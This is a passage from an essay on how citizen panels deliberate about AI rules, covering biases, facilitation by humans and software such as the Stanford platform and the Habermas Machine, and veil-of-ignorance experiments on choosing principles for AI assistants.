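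Defenders can also adopt Estlund's remedy, which is to offset one departure from ideal deliberation with another. If a panel has few supporters of the chatbot rule, its organizers could appoint a devil's advocate, who argues for the rule without believing in it. Most accounts of ideal deliberation require sincerity, and Habermas would not include such a person among ideal speakers, but in a lopsided group she may be the only source of the missing arguments.

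### Biases that people bring with them

Group polarization happens only in groups, but people also bring biases that would affect them even if they judged alone. One is motivated reasoning, in which a person judges arguments by whether she likes their conclusions. Another is the framing effect, in which describing the same facts differently changes people's judgment. In a survey, people may support a rule described as a "right to know what you are talking to" and oppose the same rule described as a "compulsory interruption".

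A mixed group might reduce motivated reasoning because its members are biased in different directions. The widower is quick to find fault with arguments for the chatbot rule, and the woman who confided in the false counsellor with arguments against it, so the group can hear the flaws in both sets of arguments even if neither person is impartial. Luskin and colleagues add that people in a discussion may want to defend their opinions, to be liked or to be accurate. They think a Deliberative Poll strengthens the wish to be accurate, because participants expect to explain themselves and cannot easily avoid unwelcome information. This is plausible, but the 21 polls recorded opinions, not motives, so we cannot tell from them which motive changed people's minds.

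The Turku experiment comes closer, because the researchers asked about facts that people might have convenient beliefs about. Before the discussion, 33.7 per cent of the opponents of immigration overestimated unemployment among immigrants, compared with 23.3 per cent of the supporters. For the level of social security benefits, 21.7 per cent of opponents and 10.1 per cent of supporters gave overestimates. Afterwards the two camps no longer differed significantly, and discussion in like-minded groups had not made the errors worse. But with only about 200 participants, a fairly large difference could remain and not be statistically significant. Participants in mixed and like-minded groups learned roughly the same amount, mostly from the briefing.

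The opinion shifts in Turku are harder to interpret. Of the 44 opponents of immigration in mixed groups, 14 had become supporters by the end of the day. None of the supporters became opponents, and their average opinion hardly changed. The arguments for immigration may have been better, the supporters may have been the ones reasoning defensively, or some opponents may have given answers they thought respectable. The researchers doubt this last explanation, because the surveys were anonymous and the opinions of opponents in like-minded groups kept shifting after they had gone home. But they admit they cannot fully separate the effect of wanting to seem respectable from the effect of deliberation.

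The best-known evidence on framing comes from short experimental conversations, not from panels. In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article's emphasis affected the opinions of people who read it without a discussion afterward. Conversation removed the effect when the group included readers of both articles, but not when everyone had read the same one.

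This is only partly good news for panels, because their members normally all receive the same briefing. If the briefing describes the chatbot rule as a matter of honesty, the participants may argue vigorously about how much honesty to require without anyone suggesting that the rule is about companionship. Mixed opinions help only if someone describes the rule differently. The widower might, but few of the other members would have his reasons for doing so.

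Mixing supporters and opponents also does not cancel a bias that everyone shares. Most people probably believe they would notice if they were talking to a machine, and may therefore think the rule protects people less alert than themselves. A balanced, well-moderated group could discuss the rule for a weekend on that assumption. If nobody in the group has been fooled, or nobody knows they have been, the group will have no particular reason to question it.

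## Equal hearing and facilitation, from Europolis to automated moderators

The widower can correct a panel's assumptions about the chatbot rule only if he gets a turn to speak and the others take him seriously. Habermas's ideal requires both, so that only the force of the better argument counts. Fishkin and Mansbridge warn that if the more advantaged participants dominate a discussion, its results are unlikely to represent the true views of the rest of the group, let alone those of the wider public.

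### Who gets believed

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political theorist Lynn Sanders argued that inviting everyone to speak does not make a discussion equal. Members of dominant groups may give other people's claims too little respect without noticing. More argument will not fix this, because the problem is how people receive arguments. Gerber (2014), in *Equal Partners in Dialogue?*, quotes her remark that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". Sanders also reviewed studies of juries and concluded that an argument's success depends on whether it has a talkative promoter.

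Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, trace the problem to language and appearance. Before a participant speaks, the others have noticed her age, race, sex and clothes, and guessed at her education and income. A man who dresses plainly to avoid seeming rich may forget to take off his Rolex. The room matters too, since a former convict and a police officer are not equally comfortable in a public building. Lupia and Norton also distinguish the right to speak from the expectation that others will listen. Attention is limited, and people stop listening to speakers who repeat themselves, offend them, or use certain words in certain ways. Others listen only to prepare their own reply.

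None of this is easy to dispute as a description of ordinary meetings. But Lupia and Norton don't measure how large the effect is, or whether a moderator and a set of rules can reduce it. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, replied with transcripts from five American Deliberative Polls, which had 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. People with higher incomes used more time but spoke less often. When the subject was health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of twenty minutes each and white participants for thirteen. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, the opposite of what critics would predict. (Nor did opinion consistently move towards the views of the privileged, as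 in the larger set of Deliberative Polls.)

Four of the five events were voice-only, and participants saw only an icon for each member of their group. They could not see anyone's clothes or skin, though they could still hear accents and vocabulary. The voice-only format may therefore partly explain the equal speaking times, in which case they are partly evidence for Lupia and Norton. Siu also counted words and reasons, which shows who contributed but not whose contributions the others took up.

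### How Europolis worked

Europolis was a harder test of these worries. In May 2009 it brought 348 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states to Brussels for three days to discuss migration and climate change. The organizers randomly divided them into 25 small groups, each with a trained facilitator and people from two to five countries. Everyone spoke their own language while interpreters translated.

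In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) studied 944 speeches about migration from thirteen of these groups. They coded each speech with an updated version of the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme researchers first developed for parliamentary debates. Justification runs from 0 to 3. A speech scores 0 if it gives no reason, 1 if the link between reason and conclusion is weak or the speaker only offers an illustration, 2 if the link is clear, and 3 if the speaker examines a problem in depth with several well-supported arguments. Respect for other people's arguments also runs from 0 to 3. A speech scores 0 for disparaging them, 1 for ignoring them, 2 for mentioning them neutrally and 3 for explicitly valuing them. The coders also recorded appeals to the common good, respect for migrants, questions and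 personal stories.

Nobody reaches the top level in every speech, and a conversation in which everyone tried would be unbearable. Gerber and colleagues therefore asked only whether each participant met each standard at least once. They combined the six answers with a model that psychologists use for intelligence tests:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ × (β − α)

Here p is the chance that a participant meets a given standard, β is her ability (with the average set at 0), α is the difficulty of the standard, and γ is how sharply the standard separates able speakers from less able ones. A participant of average ability had a 37 per cent chance of giving a sophisticated justification. If γ were 1.5, someone one point above average would have a 72 per cent chance, and someone one point below would have a 12 per cent chance.

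The other standards were easier to meet. An average participant had about a 50 per cent chance of appealing to the common good, of valuing someone else's argument and of speaking respectfully of migrants, and a 70 per cent chance of telling a personal story. One participant in ten met all six standards. Nearly 28 per cent both gave a sophisticated justification and showed explicit respect for another person's argument. This is much better than one would expect if, as some psychologists say, most citizens can offer only short, unelaborated opinions.

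At Europolis, the participants who gave the most sophisticated arguments also tended to tell personal stories, although some critics of deliberation have treated storytelling as the style of people whom formal reasoning excludes.

### Class, country and skill

Women did not score significantly lower than men, and neither region nor years of education made a clear difference by itself. Participants who described themselves as working class scored 0.39 points lower than everyone else. When Gerber and colleagues looked at class and region together, the gap disappeared among Western Europeans but was about 0.66 points among Southern Europeans and about 1.02 among Central and Eastern Europeans. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications during the discussion.

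This result is troubling, but it may be due to chance or translation. Gerber and colleagues tried several combinations of social and cultural traits and found two that mattered, and testing several combinations will sometimes turn up a difference by chance. The analysis included only 163 people, so the number in each combination of class and region must have been modest. The coders also relied on translations unless the speaker used English, French or German, and the gap appeared in just those regions whose speeches they read in translation. Translation made no significant difference overall, but it could still have removed more nuance from some kinds of speech than from others.

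The scoring method also favours people who speak more often, because they have more chances to meet a standard once. If any speech has an 8 per cent chance of containing a sophisticated justification, a person who speaks six times has a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one, while an equally able person who speaks four times has a 28 per cent chance. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore reflect how often people spoke. Gerber and colleagues describe ability as a repertoire that anyone can develop, and they draw no conclusions about how working-class participants reasoned privately.

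Skilled speakers did not dominate the groups. The most skilled tenth changed their own opinions on immigration about as much as everyone else did, and their initial opinions had no detectable effect on the others' final opinions. Participants changed their opinions more in groups with a higher average quality of justification, though in no particular direction and not simply towards the group's average opinion. With only thirteen groups, this link is barely statistically significant, but it is what one would hope to see if arguments were changing people's opinions.

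However, less skilled speakers were somewhat more likely to say they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react, and any arguments they withheld could not influence the discussion.

### Who got an answer

Gerber took up this problem in her own study of the same thirteen groups. She distinguished equal contribution (how much people say) from equal consideration (whether others engage with what they say). To measure consideration, she counted how many group members referred to a speaker's arguments at least once, neutrally or with approval. The count ranged from zero to ten.

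| Group | Number of speeches | Speaking time | Members who took up their arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working class, compared with other classes | 23% fewer | No clear difference | 39% fewer |
| Women, compared with men | No clear difference | 48.5% less | No clear difference overall |
| Central and Eastern Europeans, compared with Western Europeans | 30% fewer | 54.3% less | No clear difference |

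The last column covers only people who spoke. Several of these estimates are uncertain, and those for Central and Eastern Europeans and for working-class people's number of speeches are not significant by the usual standard. The gap for women depends partly on eleven participants who said nothing in about an hour and a half. Without them it is much smaller, though still significant. Another participant spoke for 26.5 minutes. National diversity made things worse for women, who spoke significantly less than men in the nine most mixed groups and received less consideration in the most mixed of all.

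Others usually took up the arguments of participants who spoke often (the correlation was 0.73). So part of the 39 per cent gap probably exists because working-class participants spoke less often, and a facilitator who drew them out might narrow it. Gerber finds this promising but is uneasy, since a participant who repeats himself ten times should not get more consideration than one who makes a new point once.

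She also looked at who took up whose arguments. Men, middle- and upper-class participants and citizens of the older member states tended to respond to people like themselves. In most groups, women, working-class participants and citizens of the newer member states also responded more to these dominant participants than to one another. Psychologists call this outgroup favouritism, in which people of lower status come to share the general view of whose opinions matter. A working-class woman may therefore have an equal turn and a polite audience, and still find that other working-class participants respond more to middle-class speakers than to her, even if nobody intends to exclude her.

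Gerber's measure misses people who listened closely but said nothing, and it counts a passing mention as consideration. Still, it comes closer than a word count to measuring what worried Sanders.

### Facilitators who take sides

The usual remedy for unequal discussion is a facilitator, who keeps the group on topic, invites quiet people to speak and restrains those who talk too much. This requires some power over the conversation. The facilitator decides who speaks next and when a point has had enough attention. When she sums up what the widower said, the group may remember her summary better than his words.

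In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) examined how that power can go wrong. One of them had attended weekly meetings on the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted, shouted, manipulated the agenda and threatened participants. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in what groups decided. But moderators with different opinions may also run meetings differently, so Spada and Vreeland designed an experiment that assigned the moderators' opinions at random.

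Their participants were 107 students in a politics course at Yale, who did not know they were in a study. The students were to decide by binding majority vote what written work and exams the course would require. They discussed each question for fifteen minutes in groups of four or five, and then voted by secret ballot. Every group had a moderator, introduced as a graduate student, who read out three short scripted statements. Some moderators read neutral statements, while others read statements in favour of one option, nodded when students agreed with it and shook their heads when they didn't.

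In groups with a neutral moderator, 17 per cent of students voted to write one short paper and one long one instead of three short ones. When the moderator favoured that option, about 38 per cent voted for it. On the question about exams, support for the popular option fell by about 20 percentage points when the moderator argued against it. Moderators who argued for what most students already wanted had less effect, but there were few opponents to persuade. The moderators felt paralysed by the script and thought it kept them from having any influence.

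The effects are large, given that the intervention was only three short statements and some nodding. They are somewhat less certain than the published tests suggest because, as in the Finnish language experiment, members of the same group were not independent of one another. The moderators gave arguments as well as endorsements, and Spada and Vreeland say their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. If the students were responding to a good argument for a long paper, they were deliberating as they should, although they should not have heard that argument from the person who controlled the discussion.

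Their experiment is a warning about what a biased facilitator could do, not evidence that facilitators in Deliberative Polls are biased. Organizers tell facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves, but a facilitator who is trying to be neutral might still signal approval by nodding.

Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that nobody could speak for more than a minute at a time, or speak twice until everyone had had the chance to speak once. In the discussion of written work, the rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the discussion of exams, where hardly anyone held the minority view to begin with. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a mechanical rule can sometimes protect a minority, and such a rule does not need a human to apply it.

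### The Stanford platform

In the online polls that Siu studied, which took place between 2002 and 2005, participants used software to queue up to speak, but a human moderator could still mute them or change the order. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which ran the small groups at Meta's 2025 forum on AI glasses, does without the human. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes what it does during a video discussion. A group discussing the chatbot rule would go through roughly these steps:

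1. The platform puts a proposal in front of the group, along with the arguments for and against it.
2. People who want to speak join a queue, and the platform gives them the floor in turn.
3. If the widower has said nothing, the platform prompts him to speak.
4. If someone calls him pathetic, the platform intervenes.
5. When the time for one proposal is over, the platform moves the group to the next.
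6. Near the end, it helps the group to agree on questions for the experts in the plenary session.

Much of this applies Spada and Vreeland's strict rule more flexibly. The platform has no career, no stake in the verdict and no facial expressions that could show approval. It also costs little to run in a hundred groups at once. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for AI facilitation partly because hiring human moderators to safeguard equal participation would be prohibitively expensive with tens of thousands of people talking at the same time. They want such systems to help people deliberate without making judgments for them.

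After the 2025 forum, over 90 per cent of participants agreed that the platform had given everyone the opportunity to take part. No other statement about the platform or the groups won more agreement. But 20 per cent, about 64 people, also agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

It is hard to know what those 64 people had noticed. Most participants thought the platform tried to get the group to consider opposing arguments, and a person who has just agreed with everyone else may experience a request for the other side as pressure. Some may have disliked being moved along before they had finished. Others may have detected a slant in how the platform presented the proposals. The other 80 per cent may also have been influenced without noticing it. Spada and Vreeland's method would give better evidence. Organizers could randomly assign groups to versions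 of the platform that differ in one respect, such as which side's arguments come first, and compare the groups' final opinions.

A bias in software would also be harder to average out, because the same program would influence every group in the same direction. The forum's overall result would shift, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. If fifty human facilitators lean in different directions, their influence will partly cancel out across the event, and an analyst can look for groups that moved in unusual ways.

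The rating of over 90 per cent is also limited to the opportunity to speak, which a queue and a prompt can provide. A queue does not ensure that speakers respond to one another, and may make this less likely, because someone who wants to answer the widower has to wait behind people who joined the queue to say something else.

### Statements drafted by a machine

In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the Habermas Machine, which gives software the larger task of finding words that a divided group can accept. The members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether chatbots should have to identify themselves. A language model uses these opinions to draft many group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the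 system combines the predicted rankings, much as an election combines ballots, to choose a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning draft, which the system uses to produce revised statements, and the members choose the one they prefer.

The 5,734 participants in the trials preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, participants often moved towards a shared position. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

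People still preferred the human mediators 44 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the machine, so the machine's main advantage may be its speed and low cost. It also treats people very equally in one respect, because every opinion goes into the system and nobody can interrupt, display wealth or speak at length. But the members do not talk to one another. A program processes the widower's argument, and the others see only what remains of it in the draft.

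In work from 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that summaries of deliberations by large language models persistently underrepresent minority voices. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites this finding. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI facilitation, cite it too and add that minority viewpoints are also scarce in the text from which the models learn. This does not contradict the results of Tessler and colleagues, because their groups were small and each member could object to a draft that had left her out. A person whose comment is left out of a summary of a thousand comments may never find out.

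Hafid and colleagues study how to select a few of the participants' own statements instead of rewriting them. A system that looks for consensus can still erase minorities by repeatedly choosing statements that most people like. One safeguard, from the mathematical theory of voting, is *justified representation*. If n people vote on which statements they approve of and the system selects k statements, then every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a selected statement.

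A system might have to choose five statements to represent 100 people. Eighty of them approve five slightly different statements in favour of a notice at registration, and the other twenty approve only a statement that lonely users should be able to turn reminders off. Choosing the five most popular statements would leave those twenty with nothing. Justified representation prevents this because their group just reaches the required size of 20 (100/5). But if one of the twenty also approved a notice at registration, the rule would allow the other nineteen to be left with nothing. A smaller minority has no protection, and on many questions about chatbots the people with the most unusual and relevant experience may be fewer than one in five.

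Stricter versions of the rule divide the participants evenly among the selected statements, so that a few popular ones cannot represent everyone. Hafid and colleagues also required the statements to differ from one another, and tested the methods on data from Remesh, an online platform for group discussions. No method was best on every democratic criterion, but theirs gave the best compromise between representation and diversity for selections of one to five statements.

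### Speaking and being understood

Even a perfect summary of the widower's words would not ensure that the others understood him. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* traces part of this problem to the mass media. It argues that citizens can have unequal voices even under the most favourable rules, because these media favour advantaged groups and help shape the ideas people use to understand one another. The result is what philosophers call hermeneutic injustice, in which people lack shared concepts for an experience that matters to them. If panel members know companion chatbots only from comic stories about lonely men, they may hear the widower's account as a confession rather than as a reason to weigh.

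A facilitator could ask the group to restate his point before replying to it, which might help. But no rule can make people find a point important, and it would be wrong to try, since they may have understood it and rightly judged it weak. Equal chances to speak are therefore much easier to provide than equal uptake. An organizer can set a queue and check speaking times, but according to Gerber, Fishkin has acknowledged that institutional design cannot prescribe how equally participants consider one another's arguments. Organizers can still look for warning signs by counting who took up whose arguments, as Gerber did for Europolis. The Stanford lab could do this with its transcripts of the discussions about AI glasses.

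## Impartiality in experiments on choosing AI principles

On most accounts of ideal judgment, a panel member's vote should be discounted if she backs the chatbot rule only because it suits her, but the accounts differ on which condition she fails to meet.

### Three meanings of impartiality

In one sense, an impartial person has no stake in the outcome. Firth's ideal observer is impartial in this way, and so is a referee who supports neither team.

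In another sense, an impartial judge has a stake but does not know what it is. Rawls made this idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a 2023 article on deliberate ignorance, describes the veil as hiding everyone's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. People behind it can be self-interested and still choose impartially, because they cannot tell which principle would favour them.

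Impartiality can also mean, as it does in the working list of six conditions, that a person knows exactly what she stands to gain or lose and still gives other people's interests the same weight as her own.

People with no stake in a decision can still favour those in a position like their own. *Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) reports an experiment in which three people started with unequal sums and somebody had to divide a further amount among them. Some of the deciders belonged to the three but did not know which sum they had. Others were outsiders who gained nothing from the division. Outsiders with a fixed sum of their own proposed the most equal results. But the experimenters had put some outsiders in a low, medium or high position by the same arbitrary procedure as the three, and these outsiders tended to favour whoever shared their position. A call-centre worker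 on a panel may similarly side with other call-centre workers, even if her own employer will never use the AI system under discussion.

A panel on AI can hardly consist of people with no stake, because it is convened to ask those whom the rules will affect. Organizers can turn away someone whose brother sells companion software, but not everyone who uses chatbots. They also cannot make members forget who they are, so members can be impartial only by giving due weight to other people's interests.

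Panel members need to be impartial even when the panel is a representative sample. Suppose frequent reminders would slightly reassure ninety members of a panel of a hundred and make the other ten miserable. If everyone votes in their own interest, the reminders win by ninety to ten. Selection by lot gave the ten a place on the panel, but how miserable they would be affects the result only if some of the ninety care about it.

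### The harvesting game

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asking what principles people would choose for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. He was later part of a team that tried this with real people, using a game about harvesting trees, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023).

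Each participant worked one of four fields, alongside three other players, and expected a bonus for every tree in her harvest. Some fields had far more trees than others. An AI assistant also collected trees, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. The *prioritarian* principle told the assistant to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. The *maximizing* principle told it to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richer fields, where it could gather more. These invented figures show the kind of choice involved:

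| Field | Harvest without help | Assistant helps the worst-off | Assistant maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second poorest | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Second richest | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Richest | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Average | 12 | 14 | 16 |

A selfish player who knows she has the richest field will tell the assistant to maximize. If she doesn't know her field, her choice is less obvious. Rawls expected people behind the veil to choose helping the worst-off, because the worst result would then be 8 trees rather than 4. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose maximizing, because the average would then be 16 rather than 14.

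Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to learn their field either before or after choosing a principle for the AI. They ran five versions of the study online with 2,508 UK residents in total, and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
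| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a live video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle among people behind the veil with the odds among people who knew their field. If half of those who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did. The two large studies, which had preregistered analysis plans, are a better guide than the very large but imprecise result of the first study.

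The other three players were bots in every study. Participants in study 4 knew this from the start, but the rest learned it only at the end, after they had made their choices.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the same harvests but no description of the principles in words, and the veil made no detectable difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle. Another explanation is that people infer from the word "disadvantaged" which answer is the decent one. The study was small and could have missed a moderate effect, but if its result is right, ignorance of one's position does not make people favour the worst-off unless the principles are also described in words.

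### Fairness or caution

After the harvest, participants explained their choices in their own words. Two coders, who did not know which participants had been behind the veil, marked the explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were significantly more likely to give such explanations, with odds about twice as high. One participant had not known which field they would get and "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

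Someone behind the veil might also help the worst-off simply to insure herself against getting the worst field. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness mattered more. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil (Nagelkerke's R²), while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and liberal or conservative views for 2.5 per cent.

This comparison is lopsided because people who have just told a machine to help the disadvantaged will tend to call their choice fair, whatever their motive, while a general questionnaire about risk is a much less direct measure of how they felt about a bonus of at most £1.50. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, compared choices behind a veil with choices between lotteries that affected nobody else, and concluded that risk aversion was enough to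 explain what people did. Study 4 also gives some support to risk aversion, since its participants knew that no other human could benefit and the veil still made them more likely to help the poorer fields. But Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others as well as themselves, so both motives were probably at work.

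If people in the game chose out of caution, that would not be a problem for Rawls, who intended the veil to produce fair principles even from people with no interest in one another. It matters more to the organizer of a panel, because a panel member who already knows that a rule will benefit her has little to insure against. The game's result would therefore largely disappear in a real panel if caution produced it, but it could persist if it came from a concern for fairness.

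### After people learned their position

Weidinger and colleagues partly tested this. They randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle she would choose for another round. The informative cases were people who had gained from their principle and would now lose by it, such as someone who had asked the assistant to help the poorer fields while working in one and was then moved to a rich one.

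In study 2, 66 per cent of the people in that situation kept the prioritarian principle if they had first chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. People abandoned the maximizing principle more readily. When it put them at a disadvantage, only 29 per cent of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept it, and 33 per cent of the others. People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to keep their choice in studies 1 and 3, but the difference was not significant in studies 4 and 5.

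This does not show that the veil strengthened anyone's commitment. Many of the people who knew they had a poor field probably chose the prioritarian principle because it benefited them, so they had good reason to drop it when it no longer did. Behind the veil nobody could choose for that reason, so the people who chose the principle there may have included more who believed in it. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle. In another experiment, reported in *Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance*, most players chose or switched to whichever rule paid them most once the veil was gone.

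No one seems to have directly replicated the harvesting game. The closest recent work, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), adapts an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer for groups of AI agents, so it doesn't test whether people would make the same choices again. In the original experiment, 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income, including one that maximized the average while guaranteeing a minimum. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for such mixtures. The harvesting game offered none, so some participants who chose the prioritarian principle may have wanted a minimum for everyone and then as many trees as possible.

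The researchers are also modest about how far the result applies. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they call it "only a part of the puzzle" and ask for tests with other uses of AI and in more cultures. Gabriel had expected people behind the veil to choose different principles for different kinds of AI. A preference about who gets help with trees is little evidence of how often people would want a chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot.

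### Asking people to consider others

Ordinary panels ask members, who know their own positions, to think about everyone else's. Psychologists call this perspective-taking, which means imagining another person's situation, thoughts and feelings. Empathy usually also includes concern for that person. Neither is the same as impartiality. In *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017) borrow the economist Ken Binmore's example of a gunfighter who uses empathy to predict his opponent's next move and still wants to kill him. But a panel member who cannot imagine another person's situation will find it hard to give it the right weight.

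Grönlund and colleagues measured empathy in the Turku experiment on immigration, which had both like-minded and mixed groups. They used three statements to measure empathy with people in general and three others to measure willingness to consider immigrants' perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 1. General empathy did not change. Willingness to consider immigrants' perspectives rose from 0.55 to 0.58 across all participants, but the groups differed.

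| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of immigration, like-minded groups | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Opponents, mixed groups | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Opponents, control group | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Supporters, control group | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the rises among opponents in mixed groups and supporters in like-minded groups were statistically significant. The gain among opponents in mixed groups is about equivalent to two-thirds of them moving one step on one of the three statements. It was not significantly larger than the gain among opponents who talked only to each other, so the experiment does not establish that meeting supporters caused it.

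The empathy statements also come close to asking for an opinion on immigration. One was that the Finnish debate "should primarily consider the viewpoint of Finns", and people who disagreed scored as more empathetic. Among opponents, the rise in empathy went together with a more favourable view of immigration. Caring more about immigrants may have changed their minds, or they may have changed their minds for some other reason and answered the empathy questions accordingly.

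Participants could give €5 of their €90 payment to the Red Cross at the end of the day. Only 10 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups did so (23 per cent), although their empathy had risen the most. In like-minded groups, 14 of 42 opponents donated (33 per cent). Among supporters, 17 of 44 donated after mixed discussions (39 per cent) and 43 of 76 after like-minded ones (57 per cent). The differences between mixed and like-minded groups could be due to chance, and the Red Cross is not a charity for immigrants. But the donation was the only time that considering others cost participants anything, and those whose empathy had grown were not detectably more likely to donate.

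The evidence from a real citizens' assembly is richer but less controlled. Muradova (2020), in *Seeing the Other Side?*, interviewed eleven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 citizens discussed five subjects between 2016 and 2018, including abortion, the ageing population and climate change. One member described older people, raised as strict Catholics, who remained opposed to abortion but decided to vote for change because the law affected others who were younger. If he understood them correctly, they were giving great weight to other people's interests. In a survey of 69 members, those who said they usually tried to see things from other people's point of view also reported weighing the arguments more carefully. The correlation was 0.54 or 0.28, depending on the question. Members answered both sets of questions on the last weekend, so the assembly may have affected either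 answer, and some members may have described themselves too favourably.

Muradova therefore ran a laboratory experiment on assisted dying with 127 people in the United Kingdom. Some only answered a survey, some first read a balanced article, and some read the article and then discussed the issue in a small group for about an hour. After adjusting for how readily people usually take other perspectives, those who had discussed the issue reported 0.31 standard deviations more reflection than those who had only answered the survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's usual perspective-taking, measured about a week earlier, was a clearer predictor. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on it reported 0.32 standard deviations more reflection.

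In a 2025 book, *Empathy and Political Reasoning*, Muradova reanalysed the experiment without two of the five questions about reflection, because they did not fit well with the rest. This time discussion had a significant effect of 0.59 standard deviations, but reading the article alone had an effect of 0.50, and the two effects did not differ significantly. The effect of discussion thus depends on how one scores the answers, and neither analysis shows that discussion added much to reading. But only 37 people took part in the discussions, and most participants already favoured legal assisted dying, so there were few opposing perspectives to take.

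A larger experiment in the same book had 2,014 British participants. Some read about Sarah, a fictional woman who disagreed with them about a universal basic income, and others also wrote about what she might be thinking and feeling. The writing exercise raised sympathy for Sarah from 0.31 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made participants' reasons 0.13 standard deviations more complex, according to a program that analysed their wording, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It did not change their opinions. According to research described in Pacific Standard's *Considering Your Opponent’s Perspective Isn’t Likely to Change Your View*, imagining an opponent's view can even harden a person's original position.

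There is some evidence that panels can make people more willing to consider others, but most of the measured effects are small, and nearly all are based on what people say about themselves. Sarah's readers could have written thoughtfully about her without giving her interests more weight than before.

### What members know about themselves

The researchers could hide a participant's field from her because they had invented it and had not yet told her, but nobody can hide a panel member's own age, health or job from her. Software that manages a hospital's waiting list, like the assistant in the game, could put the worst-off first or help as many people as possible. A panel member of 71 with a complicated heart condition has a good idea which principle would suit her. On a panel about software that assigns warehouse shifts, a picker knows that he would work under it and an accountant knows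 that she would not.

Institutions that withhold information to prevent bias usually hide other people's identities. Aguiar and colleagues mention French firms that tried anonymous job applications. A panel could judge hospital cases with the names removed, which would prevent its members from favouring other people but not from favouring themselves.

Members could instead imagine not knowing their own position. In 2021 Karen Huang and colleagues asked people which policy on scarce ventilators they would prefer if they did not know whether they were younger or older. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it when they answered from behind this imagined veil. This is encouraging for panels, because imagining ignorance changed people's answers even though they knew their age. But it weakens the hope that the veil will lead people to one principle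 for AI, since participants behind it favoured saving the most years of life here and helping the worst-off in the harvesting game.

People are already behind a partial veil of ignorance because they do not fully know their own futures. A healthy accountant of thirty does not know whether she will be ill, unemployed or widowed in twenty years, and a rule that lasts that long may affect her in any of these situations. The woman of 71 faces less of this uncertainty. Asking a panel to plan for the distant future would therefore make some members more impartial than others.

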